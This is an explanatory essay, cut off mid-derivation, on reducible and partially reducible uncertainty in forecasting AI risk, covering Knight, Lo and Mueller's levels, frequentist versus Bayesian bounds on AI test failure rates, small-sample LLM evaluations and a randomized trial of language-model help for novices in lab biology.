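# Reducible and partially reducible uncertainty in forecasting AI risk, and whether to estimate it by frequencies or degrees of belief

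## What does it mean for uncertainty to be reducible?

Uncertainty is reducible when more data can shrink it. A gambler who does not know how often a loaded die lands on six can roll it many times and find out. Some of the uncertainty in forecasting the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can be reduced the same way. An engineer who wants to know how often a particular AI model fails a safety test can run the test repeatedly. Other uncertainty about AI is harder to reduce this way. Nobody can rerun this century to count how often an AI catastrophe occurs, and records of what AI systems did a few years ago may describe conditions that no longer hold.

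The difference affects how a forecaster should estimate a probability. One tradition in statistics estimates probabilities by counting, for example by counting the failures in a series of trials. Another treats a probability as how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. *WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010), a paper on why mathematical models do worse in finance than in physics, tied the choice between these traditions to the kind of uncertainty involved. The paper was refining a distinction that was then almost ninety years old.

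### Knight's risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses earn profits at all. If a steady and known share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, the maker can treat the loss as a cost like any other and pass it on to the buyer, and so can every competitor. Similarly, a fire insurer pools so many buildings that its yearly losses are nearly constant. Knight called cases like these "risk". He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody knows how the outcomes are distributed, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge his factory. In Knight's theory, profit comes from bearing this unmeasurable uncertainty.

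Knight counted odds as risk whether people learn them by reasoning or from records. The odds of a perfect die follow from its shape, and he thought it would be ridiculous to throw one a few hundred thousand times to learn them. The odds that a building will burn can be learned only from records of past fires. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurial Profit*, a historical study of Knight's sources, therefore describes his risk as covering a "known or knowable" probability distribution. Lo and Mueller later distinguished known distributions from knowable ones.

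Knight saw "all gradations" between a uniform group of hazards and a wholly unique judgment. He noticed that people put probabilities on unique cases anyway. A manufacturer estimates how a new plant will do, and then estimates how far to trust that estimate. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) warn against the common practice of citing Knight as an authority for the view that one may not apply probability to unmeasurable uncertainties. They point out that he was interested in whether a business could pool its risks and insure them.

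### Lo and Mueller's five levels

Lo and Mueller wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when critics blamed the losses on the mathematical models that banks and funds had used. They argued that when such models fail, it is almost always because someone has applied a method suited to one level of uncertainty to a problem at another level. They distinguished five levels and used a casino to explain the middle three.

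Level 1 is complete certainty, the clockwork world of Newton's laws, in which anyone who knows the starting conditions can calculate every later state.

Level 2 is risk without uncertainty, or known-odds risk. A gambler in an honest casino that posts its odds knows every possible outcome and its probability, and has nothing left to learn except how the next wager turns out.

Level 3 is fully reducible uncertainty. The casino is still honest but does not post the odds, so gamblers have to infer them from play. A single model with a limited number of fixed but unknown quantities generates all the outcomes, and with enough data gamblers can estimate those quantities as precisely as they like. This assumes that the future behaves statistically like the past.

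Level 4 is partially reducible uncertainty. The casino may or may not be honest, and the rules change from time to time without notice. Past play still gives the gambler some information, and the laws of probability still apply, but even an infinite record of play would not reveal the odds as fully as if they were posted. Lo and Mueller list several causes, including quantities that drift too fast to measure and relevant facts that nobody can know.

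Level 5 is irreducible uncertainty, total ignorance that no data, better method or harder thinking will turn into odds. Lo and Mueller give no casino example for it and expect it to be the exception. Their example from finance is from 2008, when the United States Securities and Exchange Commission banned short-selling (betting on a fall in price) in certain financial companies, eventually covering 799 securities. A trading model built on past prices could not have included the ban.

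Uncertainty at Level 3 can be reduced only to Level 2, where the odds are known but the outcome is not. Suppose a loaded die lands on six one time in four. A gambler who doesn't know this rolls the die ten thousand times and counts close to 2,500 sixes. She has removed practically all the uncertainty that Lo and Mueller call reducible, but she still cannot say whether the next roll will be a six. Similarly, an engineer who has established that a model fails a test in 3 per cent of runs cannot say whether the next run will fail. Other authors use the label for something stronger. In *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025), a survey about machines that couple computers to physical processes, "fully reducible" means reducible to certainty. In what follows, it always means reducible to known odds.

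Knight's "risk" covers both Level 2 and Level 3, although Lo and Mueller equate it with Level 2. Knight's example of a fire insurer belongs to Level 3, because the insurer learns the odds from records.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers and machine-learning researchers more often sort uncertainty by its source, calling it aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the world and epistemic if it comes from lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land head or tail and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, and there is nothing comparable for the toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman then define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part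 of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part.

A bent coin shows how the two parts combine. Suppose it lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and a gambler has no idea which. Her chance of heads on the next toss averages out at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, exactly as for a fair coin. Researchers measure unpredictability by entropy, which for an even chance is 1 bit, and they commonly split it as follows:

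H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Y is the next toss, D is the data so far, and J is the hidden fact, here the direction of the bend. The aleatoric part, H(Y | J, D), is the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew J, about 0.47 bits for this coin. The epistemic part, the mutual information I(J; Y | D), is the amount by which learning J would improve the prediction, about 0.53 bits. A dozen tosses will make the direction of the bend nearly certain and remove almost all of the 0.53 bits, but the 0.47 bits will remain.

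Dent and colleagues observe that the split may not matter to somebody betting on one toss, because both parts combine into a single uncertainty about a single event. It matters a great deal to somebody betting on a hundred tosses, because a fair coin will give about fifty heads, while the bent one will give about ninety or about ten.

Reading Lo and Mueller's levels against this split gives the following table. The match is an inference from the definitions.

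| Level | Casino | Left to chance (aleatoric) | Not known (epistemic) | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Known-odds risk | Honest, odds posted | The next roll | Nothing | None |
| 3. Fully reducible | Honest, odds fixed but not posted | The next roll | The odds | Brings the odds as close as one likes |
| 4. Partially reducible | Perhaps dishonest, rules change without notice | The next roll, and perhaps the next change of rules | The present rules, and how long they will last | Removes a part |
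| 5. Irreducible | No image | Nobody can say | Everything that matters | None |

The two vocabularies use the word "irreducible" in nearly contradictory ways. In the literature on aleatoric (or "aleatory") uncertainty, it describes the roll of a fair die, which is the most manageable kind of randomness. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a 2026 review, gives the standard view that more data may improve the estimate of the distribution, but the variability remains. In Lo and Mueller's scheme, "irreducible" describes the deepest level of ignorance.

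Whether an event counts as aleatoric can also change with what people know and how they model it. The coin toss is the textbook example of an aleatoric event, but Lo and Mueller cite a machine, built by the mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that tosses a coin so regularly that a coin starting heads up always lands heads up. They draw the general lesson from solar eclipses, which were Level 5 omens three thousand years ago and are Level 1 certainties now. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that noise one model treats as irreducible may become explicable variation in a richer model that tracks more hidden variables. When people disagree about how to label a text, researchers tend to treat the disagreement as noise in the data, but clearer instructions to the labellers can reduce it. This is one reason why *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats the source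 of an uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. Researchers also disagree about what to call the errors that a too-simple model would still make after infinite data. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents built from language models, one school calls these errors aleatoric because no model in that class would remove them, while another rejects the label because a better class of models would remove them.

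Uncertainty can also be epistemic without being reducible by the data one is collecting. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a construction that can be restated as a casino game. A hidden switch is either on or off, with equal probability. At an open table, which anyone may watch, a fair coin decides every result regardless of the switch. At a closed table, where the gambler has to bet, the result is the position of the switch. Her uncertainty about that result is wholly epistemic, a full bit of mutual information, because anyone who knew the switch's position would have none. She can't reduce it by watching the open table, however long she watches, but one look at the closed table would remove it all.

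Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way of getting data, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data will remove and a part that only data from a different source will remove. In a less extreme version of the casino above, where a small share η of the observations comes from the closed table, the uncertainty does fall towards zero, but the number of observations needed grows like 1/η. If one observation in a thousand is useful, much of the uncertainty remains after a few hundred observations. As Young acknowledges, the distinction between the source of uncertainty and its reducibility was not new; Hüllermeier and Waegeman had themselves asked what "reducible" means if a learner may add new kinds of measurement. Young adds a proof that the usual definition and the usual measure cannot both be right.

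The rules in Young's casino never change, so data can fall short for reasons other than changing rules. Lo and Mueller give another example. An analyst who has only an endless record of the prices and quantities at which a good was sold cannot recover its supply curve or its demand curve, because each point shows only where the two crossed. If the analyst also has data on household income, which shifts only demand, and production costs, which shift only supply, ordinary statistical methods can recover both curves. Lo and Mueller describe this as a move from Level 5 to Level 4. That is hard to reconcile with their definition of Level 5 as ignorance that no data can remove, and it suggests that in practice "irreducible" often means "irreducible with the data we have".

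### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of trials in which an event happens over a long run. Saying that a die has a one-in-four chance of landing on six means that about a quarter of a very long series of rolls will be sixes. Statistics built on this reading is called frequentist or classical. It estimates the probability by the share observed so far and judges a method by how often it would go wrong with repeated use. The reading requires trials that are alike in the relevant respects, and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. Knight's insurer, for example, has to choose which buildings to group together, and Knight remarked that nobody would confidently say that the chance of a particular building burning on a particular day is "really" any definite number.

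On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. It is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake. Knight imagines an urn of red and black balls. A man who knows only that both colours are present puts the chance of drawing red at one in two, while a man who knows that there are three red balls to every black one puts it at three in four. Bayesian statistics is built on this reading. It starts from the degree of belief held before a piece of evidence (the prior) and calculates the degree of belief to hold after it (the posterior). The gambler with the bent coin has a prior of 0.5 that the coin favours heads. If the first toss comes up heads, her posterior is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by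 0.5, which is 0.9.

Lo and Mueller match frequentist statistics to Level 3, where the odds are fixed and can be learned from experience. At Level 4, they write, classical statistics "may not be as useful as a Bayesian perspective", because Bayesian methods can express partial knowledge, prior information and learning. They do not claim that frequencies become worthless once the rules can change, or that degrees of belief will be accurate there. Bayesian methods also work well on fixed odds, and *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* lists them among the usual tools for ordinary randomness.

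A single phenomenon may contain several levels of uncertainty at once, so a forecaster cannot always assign a problem to one level and choose the method accordingly. Lo and Mueller illustrate this with the cash held by a trading fund. On the first day, the manager knows the amount exactly. Small deposits and withdrawals then add ordinary randomness. After a very large gain or loss, investors may move money in or out on a scale that nobody can fully quantify. If the firms that hold the fund's collateral are free to reuse it with unnamed third parties, the manager may not even know what kind of danger the cash is in, as clients of the bank Lehman Brothers discovered in 2008.

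### Three questions about AI

Lo and Mueller devised their levels of uncertainty for finance, and their worked examples are a weight on a spring and a strategy for trading shares. Applying the levels to questions about AI extends them beyond anything Lo and Mueller tried. Three kinds of question illustrate the difficulties.

An engineer can estimate how often a given model fails a given test by keeping both fixed and running as many trials as the budget allows.

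AI systems' first acquisition of some capability, such as carrying out a months-long research project unaided, is an event that happens only once. Forecasters can estimate when it will happen by extrapolating from measurements of earlier systems, but developers keep changing the methods that produced those measurements.

We will observe only one outcome for whether AI causes a catastrophe this century. No earlier century had advanced AI, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

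Even the question about the test mixes levels of reducibility. The result of the next run is a matter of chance, but the engineer can learn the failure rate by running the test enough times. More runs of the same test will not settle whether the people who use the model after its release will treat it as the engineer did.

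## How much can data settle while the rules stay the same?

If an AI model and the test it takes both stay fixed, the model's failure rate is like the odds of a loaded die, and engineers can learn it by running the test enough times. They can rarely run it as many times as they would like, though. Suppose an engineer runs a safety test 100 times and sees no failures, and the runs are independent, so that for any given failure rate, one result doesn't change the chance of the next. She shouldn't conclude that the model never fails, because a model that fails in 1 per cent of runs will still get through 100 of them without a failure more than a third of the time.

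### No failures in a hundred tests

A frequentist asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100. That chance drops to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95 per cent

This is the frequentist's 95 per cent upper bound. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n after n clean runs, or 3 per cent here. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is a good approximation once n is above about 30. The engineer would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000.

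A Bayesian starts with a prior, here a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). It is convenient because updating it only requires adding the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b. After k failures in n runs, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After 100 clean runs it becomes Beta(1, 101). Its mean is 1/102, or about 0.98 per cent, which is also the probability the engineer should give to a failure on the next run. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the same formula in the eighteenth century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/101), or about 2.92 per cent.

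Another engineer who has worked with similar models might expect a failure rate of about 1 per cent and choose a Beta(1, 99) prior. After the same 100 clean runs, her mean estimate is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent, and her upper bound is about 1.49 per cent. Her bound is about half the others because her prior counts for about as much as the test. Before the first run she was already 95 per cent sure that the rate was below 2.98 per cent, which is almost the same as the frequentist bound after 100 runs. A colleague who doesn't share her prior has no reason to accept her bound.

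The frequentist bound and the Bayesian bound from a uniform prior are nearly equal, but they mean different things. The Bayesian bound means that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95 per cent probability that this model's failure rate is below 2.92 per cent. The frequentist bound means that if engineers use the method repeatedly, the bounds they calculate will lie above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, point out that people commonly read the frequentist claim as if it were the Bayesian one.

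A method's long-run success rate can differ from how sure someone should be of a particular bound it gives. If a laboratory's models all fail in 5 per cent of runs, about six in every thousand batches of 100 runs will have no failures. After each of those batches, the engineer will report an upper bound of 2.95 per cent, which is false. The method still meets its 95 per cent guarantee, because it gives a false bound in less than 4 per cent of all batches. But somebody who knew the laboratory's history would not be 95 per cent sure of the bound after a batch with no failures.

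More data make the choice of method matter less. The table gives the 95 per cent upper bound after different numbers of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Frequentist | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.92% | 1.49% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.299% | 0.272% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.030% |

After ten runs, the engineer with the Beta(1, 99) prior reports a bound almost ten times lower than the frequentist's, and nearly all of the difference comes from her prior. After 10,000 runs, the two bounds are nearly the same.

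The same thing happens when the model sometimes fails. The Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed failure rate, with the prior counting as a + b runs and the data as n. If the model fails in 3 runs out of 100, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 3.9 per cent and the Beta(1, 99) prior gives 2.0 per cent. If it fails in 300 out of 10,000, the estimates are 3.01 and 2.98 per cent.

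This convergence has two limits. First, an engineer who assigns zero probability to failure rates above 1 per cent will never conclude that the rate is higher, even if the model fails in half of its runs. Second, there may be too few runs in practice. Suppose a company expects a model to handle a million requests, and one failure in 10,000 would be unacceptable. A thousand runs without a failure put the frequentist upper bound at about one in 330, which is thirty times too high. Anyone who claims after those runs that the model is safe enough is relying mostly on a prior, whether or not they have written it down.

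### De Finetti's theorem

Both calculations treat the failure rate as a fixed number that the engineer doesn't know. Someone who thinks probabilities are only degrees of belief has expectations about the runs, but she might see no reason to believe in a "true" failure rate behind them. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that "Probability does not exist", proved that she can reason as if there were such a rate without believing in it.

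All she has to judge is that the order of the results doesn't matter. A record of 100 runs with one failure must seem equally probable to her whether the failure came on the third run or the ninety-seventh, and the same must hold for any other records with equal numbers of failures. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable. De Finetti's representation theorem states that if she judges a series of runs exchangeable, and the series could go on indefinitely, then her probability for any particular record of n runs with k failures has the form

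P(record) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

Her expectations are the same as those of someone who thinks there is a fixed failure rate θ, doesn't know what it is, and has F as a prior over its possible values.

The bent coin from the previous section is equally likely to be one that lands heads nine times in ten or one that lands heads one time in ten. The chance of heads then tails is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of tails then heads is the same, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent from the gambler's point of view, because she learns something about the next toss from the previous one. After one head, she raises the chance of another from 0.5 to 0.82.

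As results come in, she updates F as described above, and it concentrates around the observed frequency. Two people with different priors who both judge the runs exchangeable will come to agree, as long as neither has ruled out the rate that the observed frequency approaches. So someone who rejects frequencies as a definition of probability will still use them as her main evidence here, and with enough runs her estimate will be close to a frequentist's.

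The result depends on exchangeability, which has to hold for the runs she has not yet seen as well as the ones she has. That makes it a version of the assumption behind Lo and Mueller's Level 3, that the future behaves statistically like the past. Data can count against this assumption. If all the failures came in the last twenty runs, she would suspect that something had changed. But no number of past runs can show that later ones will belong to the same series. If the developer updates the model after run 50, the order matters and the theorem no longer applies. The frequentist has the same problem, because the calculation of 2.95 per cent also depends on p being the same on every run.

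Exchangeability can also fail when neither the model nor the test changes. Suppose the hundred tests are ten prompts, each reworded ten times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt. The engineer then effectively has ten results, and the frequentist bound is 25.9 per cent instead of 2.95 per cent. Real tests usually fall between full independence and this complete duplication. The same point appears in the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on using earlier results to plan how precise an evaluation will be.

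### Small samples in tests of language models

Researchers who test large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) have argued about which of these calculations to use. For a long time many of them used none, and simply reported that the model with the higher score was better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out to bring ordinary statistical practice into the field. He recommended the standard interval for a proportion, which rests on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. If a model fails in a share q of n runs, the 95 per cent interval is

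q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

For related questions, such as several about one passage of text, Miller suggested widening the interval to allow for the correlation between them.

The formula doesn't work for the example above. With no failures in 100 runs, q is zero and the interval is zero plus or minus zero, as if the engineer had proved that the model never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from about −1 per cent to 3 per cent, although a failure rate can't be negative.

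Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters in less extreme cases. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. They had set the true success rates themselves, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well, as did the Wilson score interval, a frequentist method from 1927 designed for this kind of data. Clopper–Pearson, the frequentist method that gives the 2.95 per cent bound, errs on the safe side by producing intervals that are wider than necessary.

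For simple pass-or-fail tests, the problem is the approximation, which frequentists can fix without Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian methods had a larger advantage when questions came in related groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size, and they knew of no ready-made frequentist method for that case.

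The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian side because the researchers drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assumed. When the prior matches the source of the true rates, Bayesian intervals necessarily contain the true rate as often as stated, on average. The researchers also tried priors that didn't match, and reported that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard formula and often did better. They agree that the formula is fine with thousands of questions, but many tests of advanced models are much smaller. They cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning competitions.

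The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a Bayesian tool for small samples. The tool, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is designed for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 results each. Samples can be this small partly because a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, according to the Institute's summary of the work, also titled *HiBayES*.

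HiBayES stands for hierarchical Bayesian modelling, and its main idea is partial pooling. Suppose a model has taken ten tests in each of ten subjects. In nine subjects it failed about one test in ten, and in the tenth it failed none. Analysing the tenth subject alone gives an estimated failure rate of zero, while lumping all the subjects together gives about 9 per cent. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between by using the other subjects to form a prior for the tenth. If that prior is Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10 per cent and the weight of ten tests, the estimate is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A full hierarchical model also estimates from the data how much weight the prior should have, so it pools the subjects less if they differ widely.

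The analyst no longer has to treat all hundred tests as exchangeable, but she does treat the ten subjects that way. This means that, before seeing results, she has no reason to expect more failures in one subject than in another. If she knows that one subject is much harder, she has to include that in the model.

Luettgau and colleagues also argue against reporting a single score. In their example, a developer's safety policy treats a model as dangerous once it answers more than 25 per cent of a test's questions correctly. It would be strange to call a model that scores 24.9 per cent harmless and one that scores 25.1 per cent risky. On a test of a thousand questions, each has a roughly even chance of a true success rate above 25 per cent. A Bayesian analysis can report that chance directly, and the developer can decide in advance how high a chance to accept.

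The Institute compared HiBayES on public benchmarks with t-tests, a standard frequentist way of comparing averages. The two methods found similar differences between two language models, though HiBayES gave more detail about the size and uncertainty of those differences. HiBayES also handled a benchmark on which models solved some tasks every time and others never. Nobody knows the true success rates on these benchmarks, so the comparison can't show which method's intervals contained them more often. The t-test is also a weak baseline for small pass-or-fail samples. The Institute has since released HiBayES as a Python package for analysing logs from the Institute's own testing software.

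Later work has not settled on one school. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian replacement for a common measure of language models, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers would report an average and an interval for each model, and declare a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, since for two independent scores with equal standard errors it requires a gap about 40 per cent larger than a direct 95 per cent test of the difference would. In simulations and on mathematics benchmarks, the method reached a stable ranking with fewer samples than the existing measure.

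*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the paper behind another software package, evalstats, adopts frequentist methods. But it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones, and it treats the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods as less important than the widespread failure to report any uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues' results support that ranking, since a Wilson interval and a uniform-prior interval would lead to the same decision in almost any simple test.

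### A trial with 153 novices

The choice of analysis seems to matter much more in a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology. Some researchers and policymakers worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models' safety filters were switched off.

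The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

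Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core, handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. It put the benefit on a "typical" task at 1.42 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that language models helped at all. (The matching upper ends of the two intervals are a coincidence.)

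The two figures differ in the outcome as well as the method, so the switch from frequentist to Bayesian statistics may not be the only reason that just the Bayesian analysis showed an effect. The researchers also used the Bayesian model to estimate the benefit on the original outcome, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| Outcome | Method | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
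|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Count of people who completed them | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks | Bayesian model of all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical single task | Bayesian model of all five tasks | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

Changing the method while keeping the outcome fixed raises the estimate from 0.79 to 1.32, and then changing the outcome raises it only to 1.42. In proportional terms, the change of method accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total increase.

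Making the two changes in the opposite order gives a different answer. Without a Bayesian model, the observed ratios for the five tasks were 1.05 for handling liquids, 1.25 for growing cells, 0.85 for assembling DNA, 1.54 for producing the virus and 1.58 for measuring RNA, with a geometric mean of about 1.2. Changing the outcome first moves the ratio from 0.79 to 1.2, and changing the method then moves it to 1.42. In this order, the change in outcome accounts for about three-quarters of the contrast.

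The split depends on the order because both changes bring in the same evidence, the results on individual tasks. The original comparison is based on nine people. Two more completions in the group with language models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. By contrast, 95 people succeeded at growing cells. A Bayesian model that pools the tasks uses all of those successes to estimate the benefit on the three-task sequence, which is also why its interval is much narrower.

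Bayesian statistics seems to explain little of the contrast. The researchers chose priors that only weakly constrained the answer, and a frequentist can also pool tasks, using a random-effects model. Such a model would probably not have found a significant effect, because with weak priors an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit corresponds roughly to a one-sided P-value of 0.145, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both original analyses are compatible with no benefit and with a doubling of the success rate.

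The trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Because so few people had succeeded, they also switched from the planned test, which was based on the normal approximation, to an exact test. They made this change before they knew who was in which group.

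The Bayesian estimate also has weaknesses. The researchers devised it after the trial and chose among four versions of the model by how well each predicted held-out results, although the other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The figure of 1.42 is for a hypothetical new task, so it depends on the assumption that the five real tasks are exchangeable with that one, and five is a small sample. The real tasks were also connected, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, and they chose how to divide their time between tasks.

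The language models look more useful when the outcome is how far people got rather than whether they finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how many each person completed. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and a Bayesian analysis put the probability that the models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. Counting steps distinguishes people who nearly finished a task from people who never started it, which counting completions does not, but someone worried about biological weapons may care mainly about who finishes.

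A trial with more participants could have established how much the language models of mid-2025 helped similar novices with similar tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The models available to participants changed even during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session.

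## What can data not settle when the rules change without notice?

The calculations in the previous section worked because the failure rate stayed the same from run to run. Suppose instead that a developer updates the model after every twenty runs. An engineer who knows when the updates happen can rely only on the runs since the last one, so after twenty clean runs her frequentist upper bound is still 13.9 per cent. Ten thousand clean runs of earlier versions will not lower it unless she has reason to think the new version resembles them. An engineer who doesn't know when the updates happen is worse off, because she can't tell which runs to discard.

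### Four sources of partial reducibility

Lo and Mueller give four examples of what can make uncertainty only partially reducible. One is the engineer's problem, in which a quantity changes too often to estimate accurately.

Another is a relationship too complex for existing models, methods and datasets to capture, even if it never changes. This seems hard to reconcile with their claim that infinite data would not fully remove Level 4 uncertainty, because better methods and larger datasets might well remove this kind.

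The next example is a process that is both non-stationary and non-ergodic. A process is non-stationary if its statistical behaviour changes over time. It is non-ergodic if the average over one long history differs from the average over all the histories that could have happened. The bent coin from the first section is non-ergodic because the gambler's coin will always land heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, while the average over both coins she might have received is 50 per cent. Either property can undermine the law of large numbers, the theorem that lets statisticians treat a long-run average as the true value.

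The last example is a process that depends on facts nobody can know. When a fund buys shares in bulk, its purchases push the price up. How far the price rises depends on who else is trading that day, what they want and how they will react, and the fund's manager cannot see these things.

### An oscillator that changes its period

Lo and Mueller illustrate Level 4 with a simulation of a weight on a spring. The weight swings with a period of either 30 or 60 minutes and switches between the two at random. An observer who does not know how the motion arises records the weight's position once a minute for 24 hours. She then applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the record into regular waves and measures the strength of each.

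Lo and Mueller ran the simulation at three switching speeds, each given as a half-life, the time in which the weight has a 50% chance of leaving its current regime. The average stays and numbers of switches below are approximations derived from the half-lives.

| Half-life | Average stay | Switches in 24 hours | What the Fourier transform shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.8 hours | About 4 | Two periods |
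| 30 minutes | 43 minutes | About 33 | No clear pattern |
| 30 seconds | About a minute | Over 1,000 | One period between the two |

When switching is slow, the weight makes on average about six slow swings or twelve fast ones between switches, which is enough to measure each period separately. When switching is very fast, the weight barely moves between switches, so only the average pull of the spring matters. A false model with a single period then describes the motion very well.

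The middle case is the hardest because the regimes last about as long as the swings. A typical regime is too short to contain a full slow swing but long enough to disturb the rhythm. The observer sees part of a slow swing followed by part of a fast one and can't tell where one ends and the other begins.

These results are for a record with no measurement error. When Lo and Mueller added random noise to the middle case, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the Fourier transform of a day's record showed no regularity. The two frequencies began to emerge only when the record was 50 times longer. For a weight that never switched, one day's record with the same amount of noise had been enough for an excellent estimate of the frequency.

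More data help because the weight keeps returning to the same two frequencies, while the noise does not cluster around any particular frequency. Fifty days contain over 1,600 stays instead of 33, and averaging 50 times as much data reduces random scatter by a factor of about seven.

After detecting the two frequencies, the observer still has to estimate them accurately, along with the chance of a switch and the amount of noise. Even if she knew all of these exactly, she would still need to know which regime the weight was currently in. Lo and Mueller apply this to finance in their "Malicious Markets Hypothesis", in which prices might follow exploitable patterns but investors might still be unable to profit from them.

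They also offer a rule of thumb that extreme caution is necessary when conditions change about as often as people make decisions. Much slower or faster changes usually matter less, so a trader who holds shares for a few days can usually ignore climate change, and an investor who holds them for decades can usually ignore new restrictions on high-frequency trading.

But the simulation is a mild case of Level 4, because the two periods and the chance of a switch never change. With enough data the observer could learn them all, though no amount of past data would let her predict exactly when the next switch will come.

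### A hidden dangerous state

A smaller example shows how much uncertainty a hidden regime can leave behind. Suppose that harm occurs in 1 per cent of months when the world is in a calm state and in 10 per cent of months when it is in a dangerous one. Nobody can see the state, and each month it has a 5 per cent chance of switching. A forecaster knows all these numbers. If she believes with probability b that this month's state is dangerous, her forecast of harm is

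f = 0.01(1 − b) + 0.10b = 0.01 + 0.09b

When a month passes without harm, she updates in two steps. A harmless month has a 90 per cent chance in the dangerous state and a 99 per cent chance in the calm one, so Bayes' rule lowers her belief that the month was a dangerous one to

b′ = 0.90b / (0.99 − 0.09b)

She then allows for a switch. The coming month is dangerous if the last one was dangerous and the state stayed the same, or if the last one was calm and the state switched:

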